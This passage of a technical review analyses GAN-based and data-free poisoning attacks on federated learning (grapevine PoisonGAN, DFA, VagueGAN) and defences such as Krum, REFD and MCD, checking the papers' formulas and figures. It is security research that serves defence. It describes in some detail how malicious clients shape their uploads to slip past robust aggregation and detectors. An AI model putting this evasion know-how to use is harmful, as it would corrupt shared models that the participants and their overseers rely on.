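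With so few images, a discriminator can simply memorise them. It then rejects every generated image, good or bad, and its gradients no longer help the generator improve. Psychogyios and colleagues made two main changes to prevent this. They randomly flip, rotate, zoom and shift the images before passing them to the discriminator, so that it rarely receives exactly the same picture twice. They also add a penalty to the discriminator's loss, taken from an earlier GAN variant called DRAGAN:

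$$\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{x,\delta}\big[(\|\nabla_x D(x+\delta)\|-k)^2\big]$$

Here $x$ is a real image, $\delta$ is random noise, and $\lambda$ and $k$ are constants. A discriminator that has memorised its training images gives them high scores and everything close by low scores, which requires a very steep slope around each real image. The penalty keeps that slope near $k$.

They measured the results with the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which compares the features that a pretrained network extracts from real and generated images. Lower is better, and zero means that the feature statistics match. The FID fell from almost 500 after five passes through the data to about 160 after 80. The paper calls the final images realistic, but 160 is a poor score, since GANs trained on large datasets often get below 10. (Small samples inflate the FID, so the images may be somewhat better than the number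 suggests.)

In the model degradation attack, the GAN learns all four classes and the attacker gives each generated image a random label, so about three quarters of the labels are wrong. In the targeted attack, the GAN learns only leaf blight and the attacker labels every generated image "healthy". In both attacks, the malicious clients also train on their own clean images, which keeps their local models closer to those of honest clients.

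With plain FedAvg, the degradation attack lowered accuracy by 25 to 30 percentage points according to the paper's text, or up to 25 according to its abstract. The targeted attack made the model classify 58% of leaf blight images as healthy (56% in the abstract), compared with 2.5% without an attack, while accuracy on the other classes stayed about the same. These figures are for IID data with 30% malicious clients.

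A rough calculation shows how much poison the targeted attack may need. Suppose the imitations are perfect, all clients start with equal amounts of data, and each malicious client adds $g$ imitations for every real leaf blight image it holds. Across all clients there are $0.3g$ wrong labels for each correct one, so the wrong labels outnumber the correct ones only if $g$ is above 3.3. Leaf blight makes up 23% of the dataset, so a malicious client would need to train on about 77% more images than an honest one. Psychogyios and colleagues assume that the attacker wants to avoid such large increases, because a client that takes unusually long to train may attract attention.

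### Three defences and a missing comparison

Psychogyios and colleagues tested the attacks against Krum, median aggregation and the trimmed mean. For each parameter, the median takes the middle of the uploaded values, while the trimmed mean discards the $n$ highest and $n$ lowest and averages the rest. Against the degradation attack, the median and the trimmed mean each recovered about 5 points of accuracy, and Krum about 7. The trimmed mean recovered so little even though the server knew exactly how many clients were malicious. Against the targeted attack, all three defences left about 51% of leaf blight images classified as healthy. Psychogyios and colleagues attribute these results to the defences filtering individual parameters and letting most of the poisoned ones through. This can't explain Krum's failure, because Krum accepts or rejects whole models.

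The paper concludes that the attacks are stealthy, but it infers from the low accuracy that poisoned uploads got past the defences and doesn't count how many did. It also compares the defended models only with an undefended model that was not attacked. Krum discards all uploads but one, which can lower accuracy, so some of the remaining accuracy loss may come from the defence rather than the attack.

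A bigger problem is that the experiments don't show what the GAN contributes. The attacker can read the malicious clients' images, pool them and add new images to each client. So the attacker could give each client copies of the others' leaf blight photographs, labelled "healthy", without breaking the paper's rules. The GAN provides more variety than copying, but the paper doesn't compare the two, so it's unclear whether the variety matters. Tolpegin and colleagues had already shown that plain label flipping does a lot of damage at similar shares of malicious clients.

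### Retraining on clean data at the server

As a remedy, Psychogyios and colleagues had the server train the global model for five more rounds on a clean, labelled dataset half the size of a client's. This removed the effect of the targeted attack and left the other classes unchanged. After the degradation attack, it raised accuracy from 50% to 62%.

The paper gives 62% as the accuracy of an unattacked model, which doesn't fit its other figures. If the attack lowered accuracy by 25 points to 50%, the clean model's accuracy must have been about 75%, and retraining recovered only about half the loss. Retraining also doesn't identify the malicious clients, so they can poison the model again if federated training continues. The server also needs its own labelled data, an assumption the researchers hoped to remove in later work.

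### Generating samples with no data at all

*Fabricated Flips* (Huang, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) considers an attacker who joins with fake clients and has no data. Its example is a study of a rare disease that accepts anonymous participants, so an outsider could join without any patient records to train on. The attacker receives the global model and knows the number of classes, but doesn't know the honest clients' uploads or which defence the server uses. The aim is to lower overall accuracy.

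Simply uploading random parameters doesn't work. MultiKrum accepted only 2.6% of such uploads on Fashion-MNIST and 6.6% on CIFAR-10. The data-free attack (DFA) instead creates a new set of images in every round by optimising them against the current global model. It has two variants:

- **DFA-R** passes a random image through a single filter layer and adjusts the filter until the global model gives every class the same probability.
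- **DFA-G** trains a small generator to make images that the global model confidently places outside a class $\tilde{Y}$, which the attacker picks at random and keeps throughout the attack.

In symbols, the generator in DFA-G maximises

$$-\mathbb{E}_z[\log p_w(\tilde{Y}\mid G(z))]$$

In both variants, the attacker labels all the images $\tilde{Y}$ and trains a local model on them.

PoisonGAN uses the global model's score as a stand-in for realism, but DFA has no source class to imitate, and neither of its variants rewards images for resembling real ones. The attacker only needs images that cause a large training step when given the wrong label. With ten classes, the factor $1-p$ in the last-layer step for $\tilde{Y}$ is 0.9 for an ideal DFA-R image and close to 1 for a DFA-G image. DFA still needs a global model that has learned something, and Huang and colleagues found the attack relatively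 weak in the first rounds.

To hide the upload, the attacker also adds a distance term to the local training loss:

$$L_d=\|w-w_t\|-\|w_t-w_{t-1}\|$$

Here $w$ is the malicious local model, and $w_t$ and $w_{t-1}$ are the two most recent global models. The paper describes this as making the malicious update similar in size to the last change in the global model. But the second norm doesn't depend on $w$, so it has no effect on the gradient. As printed, the formula only pulls the local model towards the current global one. That still makes the update smaller, but the attacker has to change the training procedure, so DFA is not pure data poisoning.

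### How often DFA succeeds and how often it passes

Huang and colleagues use "attack success rate" for the relative loss of accuracy, which is different from the targeted measure used so far:

$$\mathrm{ASR}=\frac{acc-acc_m}{acc}$$

where $acc$ is the accuracy with neither an attack nor a defence, and $acc_m$ is the highest accuracy that the global model reaches during the attack. A fall from 50% to 25% therefore counts as an ASR of 50%. They measure concealment with the defence pass rate:

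$$\mathrm{DPR}=\frac{N_p}{N_s}$$

where $N_s$ is the number of malicious clients that the server samples and $N_p$ is the number whose uploads the defence accepts. Unlike centroid distance, this measures directly whether a particular defence would have stopped the upload. It only works for defences that accept or reject whole uploads, which excludes the median and the trimmed mean.

The simulations had 100 clients with non-IID data, 20 of them malicious, and sampled ten clients per round. The researchers compared DFA with several earlier attacks, including Min-Max, in which the attacker knows the honest uploads and makes malicious ones that are as far from their average as possible without standing out. The table gives $acc_m$ in per cent. SVHN is a dataset of digits from photographs of house numbers, and Bulyan is a defence that selects uploads with MultiKrum and then takes a trimmed mean.

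| Dataset and clean accuracy | Defence | DFA-R | DFA-G | Min-Max |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fashion-MNIST, 82 | MultiKrum | 52.6 | 64.3 | 67.3 |
| | Bulyan | 70.8 | 59.8 | 56.8 |
| | Trimmed mean | 21.9 | 51.3 | 37.8 |
| | Median | 62.0 | 60.9 | 62.0 |
| CIFAR-10, 50 | MultiKrum | 24.6 | 24.4 | 27.8 |
| | Bulyan | 22.2 | 21.7 | 21.2 |
| | Trimmed mean | 14.4 | 12.5 | 12.6 |
| | Median | 24.7 | 23.8 | 24.9 |
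| SVHN, 86 | MultiKrum | 60.3 | 26.4 | 28.0 |
| | Bulyan | 19.3 | 42.7 | 19.7 |
| | Trimmed mean | 42.1 | 41.1 | 42.5 |
| | Median | 68.1 | 65.1 | 43.4 |

DFA often did as well as Min-Max, even though the DFA attacker knew much less. It cut accuracy by more than half in 14 of the 24 cases, including all eight on CIFAR-10. But the CIFAR-10 model was weak to begin with, because the researchers used only a tenth of the training images, or 50 per client. The ASR also includes any accuracy lost to the defence rather than the attack. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that the median does badly on non-IID CIFAR-10 data even without an attack.

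On CIFAR-10, MultiKrum accepted 86% of DFA-R uploads and 88% of DFA-G uploads, and Bulyan accepted 61% and 64%. The abstract's claim that DFA evades "all considered defense mechanisms" at least half the time on this dataset can therefore refer only to these two defences. Their results are worse than "at least half" suggests. If MultiKrum drops two of ten uploads, a random choice would accept 80% of the malicious ones. Bulyan, set to tolerate two malicious uploads, normally keeps six of ten, so a random choice would accept 60%. Neither defence would therefore have been better than chance on CIFAR-10. The variant mattered much more on Fashion-MNIST, where Bulyan accepted 69% of DFA-G uploads but only 7% of DFA-R uploads.

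The non-IID data probably helped the attack. An honest client that holds mostly one class also pushes the model towards that class, so a DFA-G upload may look like one from such a client. With IID data, Bulyan was fairly effective against both variants.

*XFED* (2026) nevertheless describes data poisoning as only minimally effective at lowering the global model's accuracy. DFA is an imperfect counterexample because it alters the training loss. The grapevine attack is a better one, though it needed 30% of the clients.

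### REFD, a defence that tests each upload

Huang and colleagues also designed a defence, REFD, around the two symptoms that they expected from DFA: bias towards one class and low confidence. The server holds a reference set with equal numbers of images from each class and runs every uploaded model on it. It then calculates two values for each model. The balance value $B$ is 1 divided by the standard deviation of the number of predictions per class (or simply 1 if that deviation is zero). The confidence value $V$ is the average probability that the model gives to its top choice. With equal weighting, the two combine into a score:

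$$D=\frac{2BV}{B+V}$$

The server rejects the $X$ uploads with the lowest scores, where $X$ is the expected number of malicious uploads (2 in the experiments).

REFD worked well against DFA. On moderately non-IID Fashion-MNIST data, accuracy under DFA-G stayed within 2 points of the 82% reached without an attack, and under DFA-R it fell by about 10 points. With very uneven data, REFD kept accuracy above 70%, compared with around 40% for Bulyan. On CIFAR-10, the attacks made almost no difference to accuracy. REFD was less effective than other defences against Min-Max, which doesn't bias the model or lower its confidence much.

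The formula may explain why DFA-R did more damage than DFA-G. Suppose the reference set has 1,000 images, and a model's counts for the ten classes have a standard deviation of 20. Then $B$ is 0.05, and a confidence of 0.9 gives a score of 0.095. Lowering the confidence to 0.5 reduces the score only to 0.091, while raising the standard deviation to 25 reduces it to 0.077. If the server uses raw counts, as the paper defines them, the score depends almost entirely on the balance value.

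The score also does not depend on whether the predictions are correct. A model that had fully learned the label shift used by Mapakshi and colleagues, in which every 3 becomes a 4 and so on, would be wrong about almost every image but could still make balanced, confident predictions and so get a good score. The server already has the labels, so it could catch such a model by also checking accuracy.

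REFD needs little computation. Checking ten uploads against 1,000 reference images takes 10,000 predictions per round and no extra communication, and Huang and colleagues found no significant difference between using 1,000 images and using 10,000. The need for data is a bigger problem. In the rare-disease study that motivates the attack, the server may find it almost as hard as the attacker to get a balanced set of real cases. REFD also has to inspect individual uploads, so it is incompatible with secure aggregation. Finally, a fixed $X$ makes the server reject too many uploads in some rounds and too few in others. With 20 malicious clients out of 100, about 36% of rounds include fewer than two malicious uploads, so the server must reject at least one honest upload. About 32% include more than two, so at least one malicious upload gets through.

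Huang (2026) repeats these experiments in the dissertation *Detecting Vulnerabilities of Heterogeneous Federated Learning Systems*, lists REFD's narrow focus on DFA as a limitation, and calls for defences that respond to attackers who change their methods. Other researchers have tried to remove the need for real reference data. In *Toward Malicious Clients Detection in Federated Learning*, Dou, Wang and colleagues (2025) have the server build a synthetic dataset from a series of past global models and use it to separate malicious uploads from honest ones. In *SD-CSFL*, Alharbi, Kerim and colleagues (2026) also score uploads on synthetic data that is independent of the clients' data.

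### How much realism matters

DFA's results suggest that concealment does not require realistic images. When Huang and colleagues replaced the synthetic images with real ones, the attack did less damage. They also left the filter in DFA-R at its random starting values, which produced images that were little more than filtered noise. On CIFAR-10 this made almost no difference. Against MultiKrum, the ASR was 50.0% with the untrained filter and 50.8% with the trained one, and the pass rates were 85% and 86%. Training the filter did matter on Fashion-MNIST, where it doubled the ASR against MultiKrum from 18% to 36%, but its purpose there was to confuse the model, not to make the images look real.

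The distance term did more for concealment, raising DFA-R's pass rate against MultiKrum on Fashion-MNIST from 42% to 70%. Zhu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Sybil-based Virtual Data Poisoning Attacks in Federated Learning*, disregard realism and choose images only for the update they produce. Each malicious client alters 32 real images, with no limit on how much they can change, until training on them would move the model in the attacker's chosen direction. Fake clients then train on the altered images. However, the default setting has 100 fake clients and only 30 honest ones, so it gives little evidence of how well such images would work for a small minority of attackers.

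Targeted attacks still need images that resemble real ones in the features the classifier uses. The grapevine GAN's images were close enough, despite an FID of 160. DFA does not need even this resemblance because any loss of accuracy counts as success.

For concealment, variety among the generated images may matter more than the realism of each one. *PCDM* (2026) argues that the consistency of GAN outputs can itself reveal poisoning. Greater realism would not fix that if the generator kept producing similar images.

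## VagueGAN: a GAN objective changed to produce noisy samples

VagueGAN is designed to generate samples that resemble real data closely enough for the attacker's local model to pass as an honest one, but contain enough noise to make the global model worse. A perfect generator would produce clean data, which does no harm, and an untrained one would produce noise that looks nothing like the real data. The attack is untargeted, and the harm is meant to come from the noise, not from wrong labels. Sun, Gao and colleagues first presented the attack in a conference paper, *VagueGAN* (2023), and a longer article with a countermeasure followed in 2024.

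### A GAN trained before the first round

The malicious client trains the GAN on its own data before federated training starts. It then replaces its dataset with generated samples, trains on them as an honest client would, and uploads the resulting update. The GAN uses an ordinary discriminator that compares generated samples with the client's real ones, so the global model is not used to generate the poisoned samples.

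This avoids two of PoisonGAN's problems. The attacker can start in the first round, without waiting for the global model to become accurate, and doesn't depend on a model that it is also corrupting. But the client needs its own data for every class that it wants to imitate. The discriminator also scores only realism, not damage, so training doesn't steer the remaining noise towards features that would mislead a classifier. DFA, the data-free attack, provides this steering in every round by optimising its images against the current global model.

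### The suppression factor

An ordinary GAN improves for as long as training goes well, so Sun and colleagues changed the objective to hold it back. They multiply the discriminator's output by $1+k$, where $k$ is a positive number called the suppression factor:

$$\min_G\max_D\;\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_{\text{data}}}[\log((1+k)D(x))]+\mathbb{E}_z[\log(1-(1+k)D(G(z)))]$$

With $k=0$ this is the ordinary GAN objective. For larger values, Sun and colleagues derive that the generator ends up at

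$$p_{\text{gen}}(x)=\frac{1-k}{1+k}\,p_{\text{data}}(x)$$

On this account, $k$ controls sample quality. The further it is from zero, the further the generator stays from the real data, so the attacker can use $k$ to choose how much noise to leave in. VagueGAN also has an unsupervised variant for data without labels.

### Why the derivation fails

The following check is not from Sun and colleagues' paper. At $k=0.2$, the fraction in their formula is $0.8/1.2=2/3$, so the generator's density would be two thirds of the real density at every point. It would then integrate to 2/3, but a probability density has to integrate to 1, so no generator can have this distribution.

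To find the real optimum, define $D'(x)=(1+k)D(x)$ and substitute it into the objective:

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_{\text{data}}}[\log D'(x)]+\mathbb{E}_z[\log(1-D'(G(z)))]$$

This is Goodfellow and colleagues' original objective with the discriminator renamed. Its optimum is $p_{\text{gen}}=p_{\text{data}}$ for any $k$, because a discriminator with enough capacity can learn to output smaller numbers, which cancels the factor.

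The formula does come out if one assumes that the discriminator still ends at 1/2, as it does in an ordinary GAN. For a fixed generator, the best discriminator under the changed objective is

$$D^*(x)=\frac{1}{1+k}\cdot\frac{p_{\text{data}}(x)}{p_{\text{data}}(x)+p_{\text{gen}}(x)}$$

Setting this to 1/2 and solving for $p_{\text{gen}}$ gives exactly $\frac{1-k}{1+k}\,p_{\text{data}}$. But $D'$ has to end at 1/2, so $D$ ends at $\frac{1}{2(1+k)}$, or about 0.42 for $k=0.2$.

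A more charitable reading is that the generator puts two thirds of its samples where the real data are and the rest elsewhere, as noise. This is a valid distribution but not a stable end point. The best discriminator would give $D'=0.6$ on the real data and 0 on the noise. The generator is trained to minimize $\log(1-D')$, which is about $-0.92$ on the real data and 0 on the noise, so it could do better by moving its noisy samples towards the real ones.

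The substitution assumes that $D'$ stays below 1. A normal discriminator outputs values between 0 and 1, so with $k=0.2$, $D'$ can be as high as 1.2. On a generated sample, any $D$ above 0.83 would make the second logarithm undefined, so an implementation has to prevent that, for instance by capping the value. The first logarithm has no such limit, so the discriminator could raise $D'$ to 1.2 on real samples that the generator never produces. This adds a penalty for missing part of the real data, and that penalty still favours $p_{\text{gen}}=p_{\text{data}}$.

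### What the factor can still do during training

In practice, $k$ can still have an effect, because real GANs rarely reach their theoretical optimum. The factor can change the course of training, and an attacker who stops early keeps the generator as it is at that point.

The gradients show how. For a real sample, $\log((1+k)D)$ is just $\log D$ plus the constant $\log(1+k)$, and adding a constant doesn't change a gradient. For a generated sample, $k$ multiplies the usual gradient (with respect to the discriminator's raw score, before it becomes a probability) by

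$$\frac{(1+k)(1-D)}{1-(1+k)D}$$

With $k=0.2$, this multiplier is about 1.2 when $D$ is close to 0, 1.5 when $D$ is 0.5, and 6 when $D$ is 0.8, and it grows without limit as $D$ approaches 0.83. The discriminator therefore pushes back harder against generated samples, especially those that it finds most convincing. If the generator trains on the same objective, its steps grow by the same multiplier. (Many GANs instead train the generator to maximise $\log D(G(z))$, as Goodfellow and colleagues recommended for early training. In that case $k$ drops out of the generator's gradient too, and it can act only through the discriminator.)

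Large, uneven steps can stop a GAN from converging, which is a plausible way for $k$ to leave noise in the samples. But the amount of noise would then also depend on the learning rate, the networks and the number of training steps, so an attacker couldn't calculate it from a formula and would have to find a good setting by trial and error.

The small datasets in the experiments may matter as much as $k$. If 60 clients share the standard CIFAR-10 training images equally, each has about 830 images, or 83 per class. CIFAR-100, a similar set with 100 classes, leaves about eight per class. Even the grapevine attacker, with up to 1,400 pooled images, got poor results. A GAN trained on one client's share would probably produce flawed images even with $k=0$. Isolating the suppression factor's effect requires comparing runs with different values of $k$ but the same data and number of training steps.

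### Accuracy with 20% malicious clients

Sun and colleagues ran their 60-client simulation for 200 rounds, so at a malicious share of 20%, about 400 of the 2,000 uploads would come from malicious clients. With IID data, the test accuracies in per cent were:

| Dataset | No attack | VagueGAN | Accuracy drop (points) | Increase in errors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fashion-MNIST | 87.97 | 85.87 | 2.10 | 17% |
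| CIFAR-10 | 76.28 | 73.16 | 3.12 | 13% |
| CIFAR-100 | 55.71 | 42.35 | 13.36 | 30% |

The last column compares the number of misclassified test images with and without the attack. The damage is small on the two datasets with ten classes. An operator who saw 73% instead of 76% on CIFAR-10 could easily attribute the drop to the choice of model or training settings. On CIFAR-100 the attack does serious damage, and anyone who knew roughly what accuracy to expect would notice it.

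The CIFAR-100 result may partly reflect lost data rather than harmful data. By replacing their images with generated ones, the malicious clients remove a fifth of the real images from training. Even if the generated images were harmless, the global model would have less to learn from, and this should matter most when there are few images per class. A simulation without the malicious clients would show how much accuracy is lost because of the missing data, and only damage beyond that should be attributed to VagueGAN.

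### Comparison with label flipping, PoisonGAN and plain noise

On CIFAR-10, VagueGAN lowered accuracy by 3.12 points and label flipping lowered it by 2.42. The difference of 0.7 points is 70 images in a test set of 10,000, and variation between runs could account for much of it. Label flipping did much more damage per poisoned sample than VagueGAN's noise, since it changed the labels of only one class, about a tenth of each malicious client's data, whereas a VagueGAN client can replace all of its data.

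Flipping one class can lower overall accuracy only by a limited amount, though. Even if the model never recognised that class again, accuracy would fall by about 10 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and about 1 on CIFAR-100, plus some loss from errors on the target class. Comparing attacks by overall accuracy therefore favours those that affect every class, increasingly so as the number of classes grows. An attacker who wanted to lower overall accuracy by flipping labels would flip all of them, as in the label shift that Mapakshi and colleagues used.

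The IID setting also limits what Sun and colleagues' re-run of PoisonGAN can show, because every malicious client already holds images of the source class and the generator can only supply more samples to mislabel.

Sun and colleagues also compared VagueGAN with the simpler method of adding various types of noise to real images. This comparison matters because if noise does the damage, the attacker might not need a GAN. Plain noise is probably a weak attack, though. Adding mild random noise to correctly labelled images is a common way to make classifiers more robust, so it can help the global model. Strong noise hides the content of the image, but also makes the client's update more likely to stand out.

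VagueGAN generally did more damage than the other attacks, but not in every setting. This is a minor weakness for an attack designed mainly for concealment, since an attacker might accept slightly less damage for a much better chance of avoiding detection.

### The trade-off between damage and concealment

The last-layer update shows why noisy samples with correct labels should be harder to detect than flipped ones. For a real dog picture with features $h$, the honest step for the "dog" node is proportional to $(1-p)\,h$. If a generated dog has features $h+e$, where $e$ is the generator's error, the step is proportional to

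$$(1-p)(h+e)$$

The $h$ part points in the same direction as an honest update, whereas a flipped label would reverse it. A noisy update differs from an honest one only through $e$ and its effect on $p$.

Errors that vary randomly between samples largely cancel out over hundreds of images, so they leave little trace in the update but also do little damage. If the generator makes the same mistake in most of its images, such as blurring every outline, the errors add up and shift the local model in one direction. This does more damage but is also easier to detect.

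Sun and colleagues measured this trade-off by varying $k$ and the length of GAN training. They found that stronger suppression or shorter training leaves the samples noisier, so the attack lowers accuracy more but is harder to conceal, because the poisoned local models lie further from the honest ones.

Every poisoning attack gives the attacker a similar choice between damage and concealment. Flipping only a tenth of the labels, for instance, would do less damage but be harder to detect. To show that a GAN helps, one has to compare how well hidden attacks are when they do equal damage. The CIFAR-10 results come fairly close to this, since label flipping and VagueGAN lowered accuracy by similar amounts. Sun and colleagues report that VagueGAN was generally much better concealed than its rivals, but their score is based on the distance between two centroids, so it captures only one way in which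 local models can differ.

The same group has since become less confident in VagueGAN's concealment. *PCDM*, their 2026 paper proposing a successor, rates its stealthiness as "Medium", above label flipping, added noise and PoisonGAN, which are all rated "Low". The rating is no higher because GAN outputs resemble one another, which the group's own defence, MCD, exploits. The paper also describes damage and concealment as inversely correlated in general, which fits the curves for VagueGAN.

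### A separate test on network traffic

One study outside the group appears to contradict these results. In *Federated Learning Under Attack*, Nowroozi, Haider and colleagues (2025) tested VagueGAN, label flipping and feature poisoning on systems that detect network intrusions. They report in the abstract that VagueGAN and label flipping don't significantly affect the server's accuracy because both are "easily detectable by the Server". If this were right, VagueGAN would fail at both damage and concealment.

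The study used two network traffic datasets, CSE-CIC-IDS2018 (CIC) and UNSW-NB15 (UNSW), and a neural network that classifies each record as benign or malicious. The server combined the models of ten clients with FedAvg. One client was an attacker, which poisoned between 1% and 5% of its data with VagueGAN. Each client held about 84,000 records, so at 1% the attacker poisoned about 840 of them, or 0.1% of all the training data.

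The results in the body of the paper are the opposite of what the abstract describes. Without an attack, the global model's accuracy was 96.80% on CIC and 80.27% on UNSW. With 1% of the attacker's data poisoned, it fell to 19.61% on CIC and 17.60% on UNSW. At 5%, it was 12.01% on CIC and still low on UNSW. These drops are far larger than those Sun and colleagues measured with a fifth of all clients malicious.

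Nowroozi and colleagues did not directly test the claim about detection either, since they ran no detector on VagueGAN's uploads. They argue that a server can recognise the attack because accuracy drops so much and because the attack changes all the features in the data, not just one. But the server can only infer from a drop in the global model's accuracy that something is wrong, not which client is responsible. It also never receives the data, so it can't check how many features have changed. The paper's discussion section draws the opposite conclusion, that feature poisoning and VagueGAN were better at evading detection than label flipping.

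The paper's history may explain part of the confusion. The March 2024 preprint of *Federated Learning Under Attack* (2024) includes only label flipping and feature poisoning as attack scenarios. The researchers added VagueGAN later and may have fitted it into an argument they had written for the other two attacks.

### Signs that the network had barely learned

There is a deeper problem with the experiment, which is visible in the label-flipping results. These are some of the figures from the tables in *Federated Learning Under Attack* (2025), with accuracy in per cent and the clients' average loss after training:

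| Labels flipped at the attacker | CIC accuracy | CIC loss | UNSW accuracy | UNSW loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 96.80 | 0.6415 | 80.27 | 0.6801 |
| 1% | 4.28 | 0.7360 | 85.54 | 0.6789 |
| 2% | 5.37 | 0.7323 | 9.51 | 0.7313 |
| 3% | 96.80 | 0.6777 | 10.00 | 0.7264 |
| 5% | 77.39 | 0.6798 | 28.15 | 0.7044 |
| 10% | 3.20 | 0.7499 | 88.16 | 0.6692 |
| 25% | 92.04 | 0.6706 | 70.97 | 0.6841 |

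Accuracy jumps around with no relation to the amount of poison. On CIC, flipping 1% of one client's labels seems to destroy the model, while flipping 25% barely affects it. On UNSW, flipping 10% gives a better model than no attack. The paper treats these jumps as evidence about how robust the model is to different amounts of poison, but it is hard to think of a mechanism that would produce them.

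The losses suggest a simpler explanation. A two-class classifier that always gives each class a probability of 50% has a loss of $\ln 2$, or about 0.693. All the losses in the table are close to this value, even those without an attack, so the networks had learned very little. When every prediction is close to 50%, a tiny shift in the parameters can move most of them from one class to the other. This fits the full tables, where accuracy in all 20 label-flipping runs was below 30% when the loss was above 0.693 and above 65% when it was below.

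The CIC accuracies also suggest that the global model sometimes assigned every record to the same class. Accuracy was 96.80% both for the clean model and with 3% of labels flipped, but 3.20% with 10% flipped. The two figures add up to 100%, as they would if 96.8% of the test records belonged to one class and the model put every record in that class in the first two cases and in the other class in the third. If so, the clean model's high accuracy doesn't show that it could detect intrusions.

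The researchers drew learning rates at random from a range in which the highest value is about 100 times the lowest, which may have added to the variation. VagueGAN's accuracies are low on both datasets, whereas label flipping's are erratic. But VagueGAN's accuracies are well within the range that label flipping produced, apparently by chance, so they are weak evidence that 840 generated records lowered the accuracy.

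The measure of success also makes the comparison between attacks unreliable. For label flipping, Nowroozi and colleagues calculate ASR by flipping all the test labels and measuring accuracy again. With two classes, this equals the model's error rate. They count an attack as successful and hard to detect when accuracy and ASR are both high, but label flipping can't meet this standard because its accuracy and ASR add up to about 100%. For feature poisoning, they calculate ASR on test data with altered feature values, so the attack can score highly on both. They report an ASR of 97.52% for VagueGAN on CIC at 1% poisoning, but describe the calculation only for the other two attacks.

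The paper's defence trains the server's model on randomly chosen subsets of features. According to the discussion section, this also works against VagueGAN, but the reported defence results cover only feature poisoning.

Nowroozi and colleagues and Sun and colleagues therefore disagree less than they seem to. Nowroozi and colleagues measured large drops in accuracy and inferred from them that the attack was detectable, but did not test this. A useful replication would start from a network that clearly learns the task, poison a larger share of the data, repeat each run several times, and check how often a detector identifies the malicious client.

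## Two defences: consistency checks and a GAN run by the server

VagueGAN's uploads usually fall among those of honest clients, so a server that looks for outliers struggles to detect them. But malicious clients upload many times during training, and Sun and colleagues noticed that a client training on VagueGAN's output uploads much the same model each time. They used this consistency to build a defence, Model Consistency-Based Defense (MCD), and published the final version in *IEEE Transactions on Mobile Computing* in February 2026.

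Another approach is to test how each upload behaves. In *Robust Federated Learning Against Poisoning Attacks* (Zafar, Teixeira and Toor, 2025), the server trains its own generator with the global model as discriminator, much as PoisonGAN's attacker does. The server then checks how well each uploaded model classifies the generated images.

### Why GAN-trained models vary so little

Honest clients also train on the same dataset every time, so reusing data alone can't explain the difference. Sun and colleagues attribute it to the consistency of GAN outputs, which share many features.

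A simple model of local training shows why that would matter. A client trains on small random batches, and each batch pulls the model in a slightly different direction. If the gradients of single samples have variance $\sigma^2$, the average gradient of a batch of $B$ samples has variance of about $\sigma^2/B$. Similar samples have similar gradients, so $\sigma^2$ is small and the average gradient varies little from batch to batch. *PCDM* attributes the similarity to mode collapse and proposes a diffusion-based attack designed to avoid it.

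### How MCD scores a client

MCD runs once every 80 rounds, in four steps:

1. The server projects the stored uploads onto two dimensions with PCA. For each client, it computes the centroid of its points and the footprint, which is their average distance from that centroid.
2. It compares the other clients with one that it fully trusts, for instance one that it runs itself. The clients closest to the trusted one supply a baseline centroid and a baseline footprint.
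3. It gives every client a score for how far its centroid and footprint are from the baseline.
4. It removes every client whose score is above a set multiple of the median score, and ignores that client's later uploads.

For client $i$, with stored points $Q_i$ and centroid $c_i$, the footprint is

$$d_i=\frac{1}{|Q_i|}\sum_{\theta\in Q_i}\|\theta-c_i\|$$

and the score is

$$h_i=\lambda_1\frac{\|c_i-c_{\text{base}}\|}{d_{\text{base}}}+\lambda_2\,|d_i-d_{\text{base}}|$$

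The experiments use $\lambda_1=1$ and $\lambda_2=2$. The first term detects clients whose models are in the wrong place, as with label flipping, and the second detects those whose models are spread too narrowly or too widely. The server compares scores with the median, so it doesn't have to know how many clients are malicious, and a minority of attackers can't move the median far.

The formula divides the centroid distance by the baseline footprint but leaves the footprint difference in raw units, so the balance between the two terms depends on the scale of the projection. If every distance in the projection doubled, the first term would stay the same and the second would double.

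### The 20-client VagueGAN test

Sun and colleagues tested MCD on Fashion-MNIST with IID data and 20 clients, four of which ran VagueGAN. The server sampled five clients per round. The baseline centroid was $(-0.05, 0.02)$ and the baseline footprint was 5.55, which is also the average footprint of the 16 honest clients. The table shows the four malicious clients and three of the honest ones. The last column was recalculated from the printed formula.

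| Client | Centroid | Footprint | Published score | Score by the printed formula |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0, malicious | (−2.52, 0.93) | 0.92 | 8.92 | 9.73 |
| 1, malicious | (−1.95, 1.07) | 1.01 | 8.64 | 9.47 |
| 10, malicious | (−1.66, 1.02) | 1.35 | 7.90 | 8.74 |
| 16, malicious | (−1.58, 4.02) | 1.28 | 8.48 | 9.31 |
| 5, honest | (0.01, −0.88) | 3.29 | 3.49 | 4.68 |
| 12, honest | (2.19, −0.11) | 8.33 | 0.43 | 5.96 |
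| 19, honest | (2.91, −1.78) | 8.26 | 0.67 | 6.04 |

The centroids barely help to identify the malicious clients. Four honest clients are further from the baseline centroid than any malicious one, so a server that removed the most distant clients would remove those four first. The footprints separate the two groups completely, since the largest malicious footprint is 1.35 and the smallest honest one is 3.29.

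The honest footprints are on average almost five times as large as the malicious ones, which is a surprisingly big gap. If batch order were the only source of variation, the gradients would have to vary about 24 times less between generated samples than between real ones. Every client also starts each round from the current global model, and its changes during training should spread out everyone's uploads. So either the generated data must have been very uniform, or something in the projection exaggerates the difference.

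The median of the 20 published scores is about 1.57. A threshold of three times the median, about 4.7, flags exactly the four malicious clients. A threshold of twice the median, about 3.1, also flags client 5, which is honest. The paper's list of experimental parameter values does not include the multiple.

But the published scores don't follow from the printed formula, which gives about 9.7 for client 0 where the table has 8.92. The discrepancy is much larger for clients 12 and 19, whose footprints are far above the baseline but whose published scores seem to include no penalty for this. Lowering the baseline footprint to 5.12 and penalising only footprints below it reproduces 17 of the 20 published scores to within 0.04. The paper's results for PoisonGAN do match the printed formula.

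Penalising only small footprints makes sense against a GAN, but it would be less useful against the heavy noise attack, where malicious footprints were about seven times as large as honest ones. It also changes which threshold works. With the printed formula, the median rises to about 3.1. A threshold of three times the median then catches only clients 0 and 1, while twice the median catches exactly the four malicious clients. A multiple of 2.5 would have worked with either version, so the separation in this experiment is real. However, someone implementing MCD from the paper could easily get a different result.

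### Detection counts

Sun and colleagues repeated each experiment ten times and compared MCD with two outlier detectors. One uses PCA, and the other uses UMAP, a method of reducing dimensions that can follow curved structure in the data. With four malicious clients out of 20, the average numbers detected were:

| Attack | MCD | PCA | UMAP |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
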